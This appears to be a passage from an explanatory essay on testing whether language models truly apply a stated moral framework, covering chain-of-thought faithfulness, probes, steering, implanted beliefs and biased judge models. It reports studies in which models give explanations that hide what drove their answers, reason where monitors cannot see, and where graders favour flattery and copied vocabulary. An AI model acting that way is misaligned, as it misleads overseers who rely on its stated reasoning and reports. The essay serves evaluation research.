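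A model that always took the same action would score 1 on stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. It would fail only the fourth condition, because it would be wrong in half of the cases where everyone agreed. A model can also be too consistent. Claude nearly always disclosed a financial company's data policies, even after the legal team had said that the internal documents had errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. The paper warns that training models to raise these scores could reward rigid rule-following.

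A framework with exact rules allows a stricter test, because it fixes the point at which the answer should change as well as the direction. Suppose the evaluator keeps G at seven years and raises D's refusals one at a time:

| D's refusals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's weight, original formula | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| D's weight, years + refusals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

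The model should switch from G to D at three refusals under the original formula and at seven under the new one, which gives a tie at six. If it switches at three under both, it isn't applying the new formula. If it switches at the first refusal, it is probably just favouring whoever has the most.

D is a poor test for one other likely misreading, years × (1 + refusals), because that formula gives the same numbers as the sum for anyone who has waited exactly one year. For a claimant who has waited two years, the switch comes at two refusals under the original formula, three under the misreading and six under the sum.

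## Whether the stated framework produces the answer

An evaluator has to ask the same question many times to find the point at which a model switches from G to D. Reading what the model writes before it answers is much quicker, but that text may not show how the model reached its answer. If the model calculates weights of 8 and 7 and then gives the place to D, it appears to have used the formula, but it could have reached D some other way and written the calculation because answers to such questions usually include one.

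*Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes *influence* (why a model gave its answer) from *process* (the steps it took). Here, influence covers whether G's urgent condition affected the answer, and process covers whether the model doubled the years or added the refusals. Written reasoning can describe the steps accurately and still omit an influence, for instance if urgency led the model to recheck G's file but not D's.

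A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so reasoning written before an answer can affect that answer. Researchers test whether it does by altering the reasoning.

### Altering the written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried the main alterations in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Suppose a model has written "D: 1 × 2^3 = 8. G: 7 × 2^0 = 7." The evaluator replaces this text and lets the model carry on to an answer:

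| Alteration | What now stands before the answer | Answer if the model relies on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Nothing, or only the first few symbols | D less often than before |
| Corrupt | "D: 1 × 2^3 = 6. G: 7 × 2^0 = 7." | G |
| Paraphrase | "Doubling D's one year three times makes 8. G stays at 7." | D |
| Replace with filler | A row of dots of the same length | D less often than before |

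The filler checks whether answers improve simply because a model does more computation when it produces more text. The paraphrase checks whether the answer depended on the exact wording instead of the meaning. Lanham and colleagues found that neither extra computation nor particular phrasing seemed to explain why written reasoning helped. The model relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger models relied on it less on most of the tasks.

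As with rewording tests, the evaluator has to allow for some answers changing on a simple rerun. If a model still chooses D after reading the corrupted "= 6", its answer may not depend on the text, or it may have corrected the mistake. Letting the model write more before it answers helps distinguish these cases, because a correction will often appear in what it writes.

These tests show whether a model's written reasoning can serve as evidence, but they don't measure uptake directly. A model might write that A's claim carries the greater weight because A is in pain, and then choose A for that reason. Its reasoning would be faithful, but it would still be copying vocabulary. Another model might do the multiplication internally and choose D without writing any reasoning. If its choice changes correctly when the formula changes, the formula determined the answer.

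### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Another kind of test adds an influence to the prompt and checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They either arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always "(A)" or suggested a particular answer in the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

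In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so about 39% of the time.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes current versions of this design. A separate model, called a monitor, checks the written reasoning, without the final answer, for signs of the outside influence. One set of questions includes suggestions that encourage a wrong moral judgment, which is close to what an evaluator of frameworks needs.

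In the clinic example, the most useful influence to add is urgency, which drives the default answer and which the formula leaves out. The evaluator makes G's condition urgent and reads the reasoning in every case where the choice moves from D to G. All of these cases fail the invariance test, so the evaluator needs the reasoning to tell two kinds of failure apart. A model that writes "the formula favours D, but G can't wait" has openly set the framework aside. If the model instead now gives G the greater weight and never mentions urgency, it is using the framework to disguise the default answer.

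Some of those moves will happen by chance. Suppose 30 of 100 choices move to G once G is urgent, 5 move when the evaluator only reruns the original prompt, and the reasoning mentions urgency in 8 of the 30. Urgency probably caused about 25 of the moves, so the model mentioned it in roughly a third of the cases where it mattered. Since the model left urgency out of the rest, any calculation it writes may omit what determined the answer, even when the answer is right.

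### Hard problems without written working

Models can now do a lot of reasoning that they don't write down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the institute's finding that, with no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

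The trend toward models that need to write less probably won't reverse by itself, because developers want better text prediction for its own sake. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect.

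The clinic's formula takes a few seconds of mental arithmetic, so a current model will very likely choose D even if an evaluator deletes its reasoning. Truncation can therefore no longer distinguish a model that uses the formula from one that only mentions it. Harder cases, such as counting refusals in files of several hundred pages, help for a while. It may be simpler to forbid written reasoning and vary the formula, because then the evaluator doesn't have to trust any explanation.

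### High-stage reasons and lower-stage choices

A model's reasons sometimes don't fit its choice, and an evaluator can see this without altering anything. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, by Kasat, Singh and colleagues, looked for such mismatches in the responses of 13 models to six moral dilemmas. In one of them, the Heinz dilemma, a man can't afford a drug that could save his dying wife and considers stealing it. Each model answered every dilemma three times under each of three prompts, which asked for a plain answer, step-by-step reasoning, or the response of a moral philosopher.

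A judge model then assigned each response to one of six stages of moral development, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed. At stages 1 and 2 people appeal to punishment and self-interest, at 3 and 4 to social expectations and rules, and at 5 and 6 to abstract principles. The paper compares the models with its estimate for people:

| Stage | Models' responses | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
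| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The models' responses fell in the top two stages 86% of the time, and the average hardly varied with the dilemma, the prompt or the size of the model. Kasat and colleagues hypothesize that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it. They say that only evidence from inside the models could confirm this.

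The language is certainly there. Whether the rest follows depends on several premises, and most of them are shaky.

The human column is a poor basis for comparison. Kasat and colleagues attribute its figures partly to the Moral Machine study, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not sort their reasons into Kohlberg's stages. Even with perfect norms, a difference from the average adult wouldn't be evidence of imitation, because a lecturer in moral philosophy would also score far above stage 4.

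The size of the difference is also unclear. The paper measures it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which usually runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. One chart shows the models ranging from about 0.20 to 0.76, while another shows every model above 0.60, so at least one must be wrong. The pooled percentages in the table give about 0.36, though an average over separate models, which the paper gives as 0.71, can be higher. The 86% figure has a similar problem. According to an appendix, only two of the 13 models gave any stage 4 responses, at about 11% each, which would make stage 4 less than 2% of the total rather than 10%.

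All six dilemmas are famous, and textbooks on Kohlberg print sample answers to the Heinz dilemma for each stage. A model that recalls those answers will produce stage 6 language when asked. The scoring could inflate the result further, because developers train models, including the judges, to give answers that appeal to rights and universal principles. Kasat and colleagues concede that this could make their interpretation circular. Three judges gave average stages between 5.35 and 5.47, but similar averages don't show that they agreed on individual responses, and no human graders checked the scores.

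The paper's argument from uniformity matters most for frameworks, and it seems backwards. The paper treats the models' consistency across dilemmas as a sign that they aren't reasoning about the dilemmas at all. But a stage is a coarse label for a whole response, and a committed Kantian would also score at stage 6 on every dilemma. The models' choices did vary with the dilemma. They nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and broken promise cases, and nearly always followed it when a doctor had to decide whether to tell the truth. If a prompt contains the clinic's formula, an evaluator wants the same kind of reasoning in every case, with verdicts that vary between cases.

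Overall, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated, but some models paired stage 5 or 6 reasons with choices that the paper places at stage 3 or 4. The gaps were largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for two large reasoning models. These mismatches are not good evidence of vocabulary copying, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices, and people at any stage can decide for or against stealing the drug. One of the paper's charts treats breaking the rule as the principled choice. By that standard, a doctor who tells a patient the truth because patients have a right to know would count as a mismatch, even though the doctor's reason and choice are coherent.

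Kasat and colleagues suggest a better test for future work, using pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding response conflicts with the choice that logically follows. Such pairs are easy to write when the framework is stated, because it determines which choice follows. For example, any scorer would mark "Every refusal is a burden the clinic imposed, so the place goes to A" as a mismatch, because B is the one the clinic refused.

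### Reasons given before and after a choice

Reasoning that a model writes after its choice can't have produced that choice. Comparing it with reasoning written before the choice therefore shows what a model's reasons look like when they can only be justifications. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups varied in size from one person to five, and in age, gender, fitness and social status.

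A judge model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types. Eight appeal to consequences, such as saving the most lives, and eight appeal to duties or rights, such as treating everyone equally. On a sample that people had also labelled, the judge model's precision and recall were both around 85%. The last column below covers cases where one group was larger, and a score of 1 means always saving the larger group.

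| Order | Reasons from consequences | Reasons from duties | Score for saving more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then choice | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.79 |
| Choice, then reasons | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0.64 |

When the models chose first, they appealed to consequences more often but saved fewer people. Samway and colleagues suspect that a model forced to choose immediately relies on associations from its training, such as one between doctors and social value, and then justifies the choice. The abstract describes reasoning before the choice as mostly deontological, but in these averages it is very slightly more consequentialist than deontological.

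A model can choose to save fewer people and still give a coherent consequentialist reason. The consequentialist types of reasoning include saving whoever will contribute most to society, which fits rescuing one doctor instead of five criminals.

The right-hand column may be the more useful result for judging faithfulness. Asking for the choice first is a kind of truncation test, since it removes any written reasoning before the answer. The score rose by 0.15 when the models wrote their reasoning first, so the request to reason first changed some choices, although the instructions also differed slightly.

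Samway and colleagues also found that reasons correlated more strongly with choices when models wrote the reasons first. Models that often cited the number of lives were more likely to save the larger group, and this link was much weaker when the reasons came after the choice. They take this as a sign that reasoning before a choice is more faithful, but say they can't establish causation. Because the correlation is across whole models, it would look the same if some models gave more weight to numbers and also mentioned them more, without any particular reason producing any particular choice. An evaluator should still ask for the reasoning first, and give no credit for an explanation that comes only after the answer.

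### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. These can contain information that never reaches the written reasoning. The standard tool for finding it is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that takes the activations as input and predicts some fact about the text:

prediction = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

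The *h*'s are the activations at one point in the model. Researchers choose the *w*'s and *b* so that the predictions fit examples with known answers, then test the probe on new examples. If it predicts those well, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read.

They needn't contain it as something the model worked out. Suppose a probe predicts the logarithm of a claimant's weight almost perfectly. That seems to show that the model applied the formula. But

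log₂(weight) = log₂(years waited) + earlier refusals

so the probe only has to add two things. If the model represents the wait on a logarithmic scale and the refusals as a plain number, as it might after merely reading the file, the probe does the clinic's calculation itself. An evaluator can check by running the same probe on prompts that leave the formula out. If it does just as well there, it hasn't detected the framework. A failure would prove little as well, since the model might store the weight in a form that a linear probe can't read. Even a successful probe shows only that the model encodes the information, which van Duijn and colleagues distinguish from using it.

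*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses probes and tests of behaviour to measure how deeply a model believes a false fact that researchers have implanted. The researchers tried asserting the fact in a prompt, training the model on about 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, and editing the model's weights directly, which mostly failed. They wrote 20 versions of the prompt and kept the most persuasive. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

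One of the facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test *generality*, the researchers gave the model tasks that depend on the fact but don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test *robustness*, they told the model to rely on common sense and first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

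| Test | Fact in the prompt | Fact trained in |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Passes, except on absurd facts | Passes, except on some absurd facts |
| Robustness | Mostly fails | Mostly passes, with trouble on absurd facts |
| Standard truth probe | Reads most of the facts as true | Reads most of the facts as true |
| Stricter truth probe | Tells them from real facts | Fails to tell the most plausible ones from real facts |

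The generality tests resemble novel-consequence probes, and prompted models passed them. This is encouraging for anyone who puts a framework in a prompt, but Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and say that normative beliefs may behave differently.

Prompting's failure under pressure matters less for frameworks than for beliefs, because uptake doesn't require belief. A clerk can apply the clinic's formula all day and think it unjust. One of the pressure tests also told the model outright to answer by what it really believed, and a model that then drops the implanted fact is following a new instruction. A fairer test for the clinic would have a user with no authority over the rules protest that G is in pain. If the model gives way, its uptake is fragile in a way that should worry the clinic.

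The two truth probes show how much a probe's results depend on its training examples. Slocum and colleagues trained the standard probe on 200 ordinary questions with true and false answers. It classified the prompted falsehoods as true, although beliefs produced by the same kind of prompt collapsed in debate. The probe may detect what is true according to the text the model is given, which would make it better evidence of uptake than of belief.

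For the stricter probe, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts they hadn't implanted, and searched for any pattern that separated false from true. They left out one fact at a time and tested the probe on it. The probe identified most of the false facts, but they warn that this doesn't prove the model disbelieved them. The invented documents contained more words for surprise than normal web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference.

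### Changing the internal activity

Researchers can get better evidence about causes by *steering*, which means altering the activations while the model runs. In the simplest version, they find a direction *v* in the activations, for instance by comparing responses in two styles, and add a multiple of it, *cv*, to the activations *h*. If the output changes as predicted, activity along that direction can influence the output.

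Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) applied this to moral theories in *Where Paths Split*. They looked for places in three small models where components relevant to both utilitarianism and deontology feed into units specific to one of them, and blocked the path to the unwanted theory. On everyday dilemmas from Reddit, Llama 2's probability of naming utilitarianism rose from 62% to 84% when they blocked deontology and fell to 20% when they blocked utilitarianism. The method worked less well on Vicuna, where blocking deontology lowered that probability from 81% to 61%.

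A further step lets the user request a mixture. Let *a* be the deontological direction minus the utilitarian one, and let α_D and α_U be the requested shares. The smallest change to the activations that produces those shares is

Δ*h* = [(1/*k*) log(α_D/α_U) − *a*·*h*] / ‖*a*‖² × *a*

where *k* is a scaling constant. Say that *k* = 1, *a*·*h* = 0.5, ‖*a*‖² = 2, and the user wants 80% utilitarianism. The logarithm of 0.2/0.8 is −1.39, so the change is (−1.39 − 0.5)/2, or about −0.94, times *a*. That brings *a*·*h* down to −1.39, which corresponds to odds of four to one for utilitarianism.

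Yuan and colleagues compared this with a prompt that simply stated the desired weights. These are the average probabilities that Llama 2 would name utilitarianism as its perspective:

| Requested | Prompt only | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 82.7% |
| 60% | 76.4% | 62.1% |
| 50% | 36.8% | 51.1% |
| 40% | 9.6% | 40.7% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 16.8% |
| 0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

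The prompt tended to push the model to one extreme or the other, while steering allowed more gradual adjustment and was far more accurate for mixtures. But someone who gives a model a single framework wants one of the extremes, where the prompt was already almost exact.

However, the method's precision was measured on vocabulary. The models began their answers with "From a", and the score compares the probabilities that the next word is "utilitarian" or "deontological". The method also finds some of its units by how closely they align with the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology", so it may partly be steering the label. People read 100 outputs from each of two models and judged that the justification matched the named theory in 81% of cases for Llama and 85% for Vicuna, so more than the label usually changed. Nobody counted how often the verdicts on the dilemmas also changed, which an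 evaluator would need to know to tell whether a model had adopted the framework.

The clinic's formula would allow a sharper experiment. An evaluator finds the activity that seems to represent a claimant's weight, copies it from a prompt about somebody else into the prompt about D and G, and leaves everything else alone. D has waited one year with three refusals, and G's weight is 7. The choice should depend on what the copied activity really carries:

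| Copied activity carries | From someone with 3 years, 1 refusal | From someone with 4 years, 1 refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The weight | G (6 against 7) | D (8 against 7) |
| Only the refusals | G (2 against 7) | G (2 against 7) |
| Only the years | D (24 against 7) | D (32 against 7) |

Copying activity that encodes the years and refusals separately would give the same results as copying activity that encodes the weight. To tell these apart, the evaluator can copy from a prompt with the original formula into one where weight is years plus refusals. If the model represents weight in the same way under both rules, a copied weight of 8 still beats G's 7, but copying four years and one refusal gives a weight of 5 under the new rule, so G gets the place. Making an equally large change in a random direction should not affect the choice.

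## Graders that reward the right words

A short program can mark most of the clinic's cases, but it can't mark an essay on what Kant would think of a particular lie, or an explanation of why G should wait. Free text needs a grader, and a grader can give credit for a framework's terms even when the model didn't use the framework to reach its answer. A test with such a grader will count copied vocabulary as adoption of the framework.

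### Keywords, rubrics and judge models

The simplest grader counts keywords. Suppose it gives one point each for "weight", "years waited" and "refusals". In the original clinic case, the formula favours B. The answer "Taking years waited and earlier refusals into account, A's claim carries the greater weight" scores three out of three, even though it picks the wrong claimant. The correct answer "B has been waiting longer and has already been sent away once" scores zero because it contains none of the keywords. Keyword counting is easy to run and perfectly consistent, but it measures only vocabulary, which a model can copy without adopting the framework.

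A rubric replaces the keywords with criteria, but a poorly worded criterion can still reward vocabulary. A reply can meet "mentions earlier refusals" just by using the right terms, but it can't meet "ranks B above A because the clinic refused B" that way. The result also depends on how the criteria are combined. CL-bench fails a whole response for one missed item, and a rule that strict can hide a correct verdict.

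A judge model, which usually works from a rubric, costs much less than an expert and can recognise a point made in unfamiliar words. But it can also respond to a reply's style instead of its content. This was one of the worries about the judge that Kasat and colleagues used to sort responses into Kohlberg's stages.

### What judge models favour

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this with pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In a jargon pair, a plain remark that exercise helps blood pressure was reworded to use the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers counted how often a model's choice conflicted with the majority's.

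The researchers tested four reward models, which score replies during another model's training, and three judge models. The reward models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The judge models disagreed with people most about length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

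The evidence that judge models reward technical terms is therefore weaker than the evidence that they reward vague replies. Rewarding vague replies is still a problem when testing whether a model has adopted a framework, because copied vocabulary is often vague. For example, "taking years waited and earlier refusals into account" doesn't specify a calculation.

Layout can also affect which reply a grader prefers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judge models pairs of replies with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly favoured the formatted version, choosing it 73% to 97% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time on average, though the human sample is small. The order of the replies, which earlier studies had found to matter, made almost no difference.

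*BiasScope* (2026) describes another bias, in which a judge model gives too much credit to authoritative phrases such as "studies show". "According to the clinic's formula" might have a similar effect, but that would need its own test. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached invented labels to pairs of replies. Both of their judge models favoured replies labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and favoured both over those labelled as a language model's.

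### MoReBench and its five theories

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics and a judge model to grade moral reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A separate theory set has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five moral theories. Each prompt in this set includes the name of a theory, a one-paragraph definition and an instruction to reason and decide based on that theory, so the set comes close to testing whether a model has adopted a framework.

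Every criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, excluding zero, and a negative weight marks something a response should avoid. The formula printed in the paper would reward a response for meeting the negative criteria, which contradicts the paper's own description. The intended rule, ignoring minus signs, is

score = 100 × (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / (all weights)

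A response that meets a +3 criterion, misses a +2 and avoids a −3 scores 100 × (3 + 3) / 8 = 75. These are the average scores of 14 models on the theory set:

| Theory | What decides whether an act is right | Final answers | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Whether everyone could act on the same principle | 77.4 | 65.9 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | The balance of good over bad consequences | 76.0 | 64.8 |
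| Aristotelian virtue ethics | What a virtuous person would do | 73.5 | 58.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | Principles that nobody could reasonably reject | 73.1 | 62.6 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | Rules that self-interested bargainers would accept | 68.8 | 56.7 |

Chiu and colleagues conclude that models are better at some theories than others, perhaps because Kant and utilitarianism are common in academic writing. But each theory had its own scenarios and rubrics, so stricter contractarian criteria could produce the same pattern. Their significance test allows for differences between models but not between scenarios.

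The scores for written reasoning are harder still to interpret, because several companies publish only a summary of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0 on its published reasoning and 73.4 on its final answers, but it seems unlikely that the model used the theory in its answers and not in its reasoning. The paper also gives no scores for the same scenarios without the theory in the prompt, so readers can't tell how much including it affected the results. All five theories were in the training data, so recall could also explain the scores.

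The judge model itself did fairly well. Two experts independently marked 7,176 pairs of a response and a criterion, and the researchers took one expert's mark for each pair as correct. They scored the judges with F1, which combines how many of a judge's yeses are right with how many of the true yeses it finds, and averaged this with the same figure for noes. On the worst of five groups of responses, GPT-5 reached 77.5%. GPT-OSS-120B reached 76.3% at about an eightieth of the cost, so the researchers used it for everything else. Human experts reached only 72.9% by the same measure, which suggests that many criteria are open to dispute whoever applies them. (The paper also reports a kappa of 0.75 between the two experts. That would normally go with an F1 of about 88%, so the two figures are hard to reconcile.)

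F1 doesn't measure whether a judge's errors favour one kind of reply. A judge whose mistakes all favour replies full of Kantian terms can have the same F1 as one whose mistakes are random.

### Naming a consideration and following it

Even a perfectly accurate judge would reward vocabulary if the criteria gave points for it. The paper includes the full rubric for one ordinary scenario, in which a climber shows signs of altitude sickness and the team must either push on for research or turn back. Half of the 20 criteria begin with "identifies", "recognizes", "considers" or "concedes". Only two, worth 5 of the 51 points, test whether the conclusion fits the reasons. A response could mention every consideration, reach a decision unrelated to them, and still score 46 out of 51, or 90%.

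The theory set may be better. Its experts had to write criteria according to the theory, and their instructions mention whether the arguments lead to the conclusion. The instructions also allow a criterion to require a definite answer. But a criterion in a rubric for Kant can still check whether a response names his ideas, as in "States the principle behind the lie", or follows them, as in "rejects the lie because not everyone could act on that principle". Before trusting a score, an evaluator should add up the weights of each kind of criterion.

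Some evidence suggests that the ordinary rubrics reward coverage. Chiu and colleagues had philosophers write high-quality analyses of about 500 words each for 30 scenarios. Those analyses averaged 53 to 55 points, while the models' final answers averaged 72.3 across the 500 scenarios in the public set. The models more likely scored higher because they wrote about 50% more, and so mentioned more of the listed points, than because they reason better than the philosophers. *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, adds that the rubrics had trouble distinguishing medium-quality from high-quality reasoning.

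The researchers knew that length helps, so they also report a corrected score:

corrected score = score × 1000 / average length in characters

On the theory set, GPT-5 scored 79.1 with final answers of 4,200 characters, or 18.8 points per 1,000 characters. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.2 with 2,563 characters, or 25.0 points per 1,000, so it ranks above GPT-5 after the correction for length. But this correction favors short answers too much. An empty remark about the climbers still earns 6 of the 51 points, or about 12%, by avoiding both of the bad criteria. A model that always answered in 50 characters and scored 12 would have a corrected score of 240.

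### Zhu and Lazar's reply

Chiu and colleagues took the models' scores as a sign of weak moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, blame the grading instead. An open answer can't include every relevant point, they argue, so leaving one out doesn't show that the model failed to see it. They gave models the same task as the human experts, which was to write a rubric for each scenario, and had a judge model check whether each human criterion appeared somewhere in the model's list. The open answers in this table are scored against the human rubrics for the same 100 scenarios:

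| Model | Human criteria captured in its rubric | Score of its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |

The results for the three large models support Zhu and Lazar's argument, but the bottom two rows are harder to reconcile with it. A 3-billion-parameter model came within 8 points of the best model at writing rubrics, and an 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of the considerations in the human rubrics. That may be so, but the matching could also be too lenient. The judge saw a whole list and only had to find one item that made the same underlying point as a human criterion, even as a negation. An item such as "considers the effects on everyone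 involved" might match half a dozen human criteria.

An evaluator could check how much of the 81.2% comes from generic items by giving the judge a rubric that the model wrote for a different scenario. If that rubric still captured 70% of the human criteria, generic items would account for most of the 81.2%. Zhu and Lazar report no such control. Their separate comparison across all 500 public scenarios used an automatic measure of text similarity and found a close match for only 53.5% of the human points. They acknowledge that this measure misses some points that have the same meaning but different wording, so the true figure may lie between 53.5% and 81.2%.

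They also argue that the human criteria are too narrow. In one scenario, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. GPT-5.4's answer failed a human-written criterion that required an honest assessment of whether a small dormitory room would be suitable and humane. It passed a model-written criterion that only required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether the campus would suit the dog. Across 5,181 matched pairs like this, answers met the human-written criterion 81.4% of the time and the model-written one 89.4%.

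MoReBench's instructions call for criteria that most good responses would meet. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the human-written criteria broke this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Average scores rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and nearly all of the gain came from the rewritten criteria.

This is a good reason to stop treating the original scores as proof of weak reasoning, but not to treat the new ones as proof of strong reasoning. One original criterion rewarded an answer for explaining that refusing medication would leave a therapist with no clear way forward. The rewritten version rewards any answer that addresses the practical implications of declining medication. Scores on the rewritten criteria rose above 94% for all five models sampled, including Gemma 3 4B. A criterion that nearly every answer meets can't distinguish good reasoning from a list of topics. Zhu and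 Lazar acknowledge that rubrics of this kind don't test whether a recommendation fits the reasons given for it.

They are right that, on an open moral question, a narrow criterion can lower the score of a good answer that reasons differently. This is much less of a worry with a stated framework, which limits the acceptable lines of reasoning. Under the clinic's formula, any full justification for choosing B must credit B for the refusal, so a criterion can fairly require that step.

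### Auditing a grader

An evaluator can find out how much a grader depends on vocabulary before using it. The four replies to the case of A and B are enough to begin with, since they combine the formula's terms or plain words with the formula's verdict or the default. Suppose the grader gives them these invented scores:

| | Follows the formula (B) | Gives the default (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Framework terms | 0.9 | 0.7 |
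| Plain words | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The effect of the terms is the average gain from adding them while the substance stays the same, and the effect of the substance is the average gain from following the formula while the wording stays the same:

effect of terms = [(0.9 − 0.6) + (0.7 − 0.2)] / 2 = 0.4

effect of substance = [(0.9 − 0.7) + (0.6 − 0.2)] / 2 = 0.3

So this grader gives more weight to words than to substance. It scores a reply with the framework's terms and the wrong verdict (0.7) above a plain reply with the right one (0.6), so a pass mark of 0.65 would pass the wrong reply. Following the formula adds 0.4 to a plain reply but only 0.2 to one that uses the terms, so the grader is worse at detecting a wrong verdict when the terms are present. An evaluator wants a grader with an effect of 0 for terms and 1 for substance, which is the reverse of a keyword counter.

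For an audit, the evaluator should write the four replies for several dozen cases, with A as the right answer in half of them so that the grader can't succeed by favouring one name. All four replies to a case should have about the same length and layout, because both affect judge models' scores. A fifth reply is also useful: "B has waited longer, so B gets the place." It reaches the right verdict by ordinary queue order and leaves out the refusal, so a grader meant to assess reasoning should mark it down.

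### Better ways to grade

The simplest remedy is to have a program score the choice of claimant and to keep the judge model's score for the explanation separate. A high score for the explanation then can't make up for a wrong choice in cases where the framework and the default disagree.

When grading explanations, the evaluator can first remove the framework's terms. "A's claim carries the greater weight" becomes "A's claim is stronger", which makes it easier to see that the reply gives no reason for the claim. Another model can do the rewriting and put every reply into the same plain layout, which also removes any advantage from headings and bullet points. The rewriting model may add reasoning that the reply lacked. To check for this, the evaluator can have it rewrite replies that only copy the vocabulary and see whether their reasoning improves.

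It is still worth having experts review a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote each one or whether its prompt included the framework. It also helps to delete the verdict and ask each expert which claimant the remaining reasoning supports under the formula. If the experts say B and the model chose A, the explanation doesn't match the choice. If they can't tell, the explanation was too vague to support either claimant, however many of the right words it contained. At least two experts should read each reply, because MoReBench's experts often disagreed even on yes-or-no judgments.
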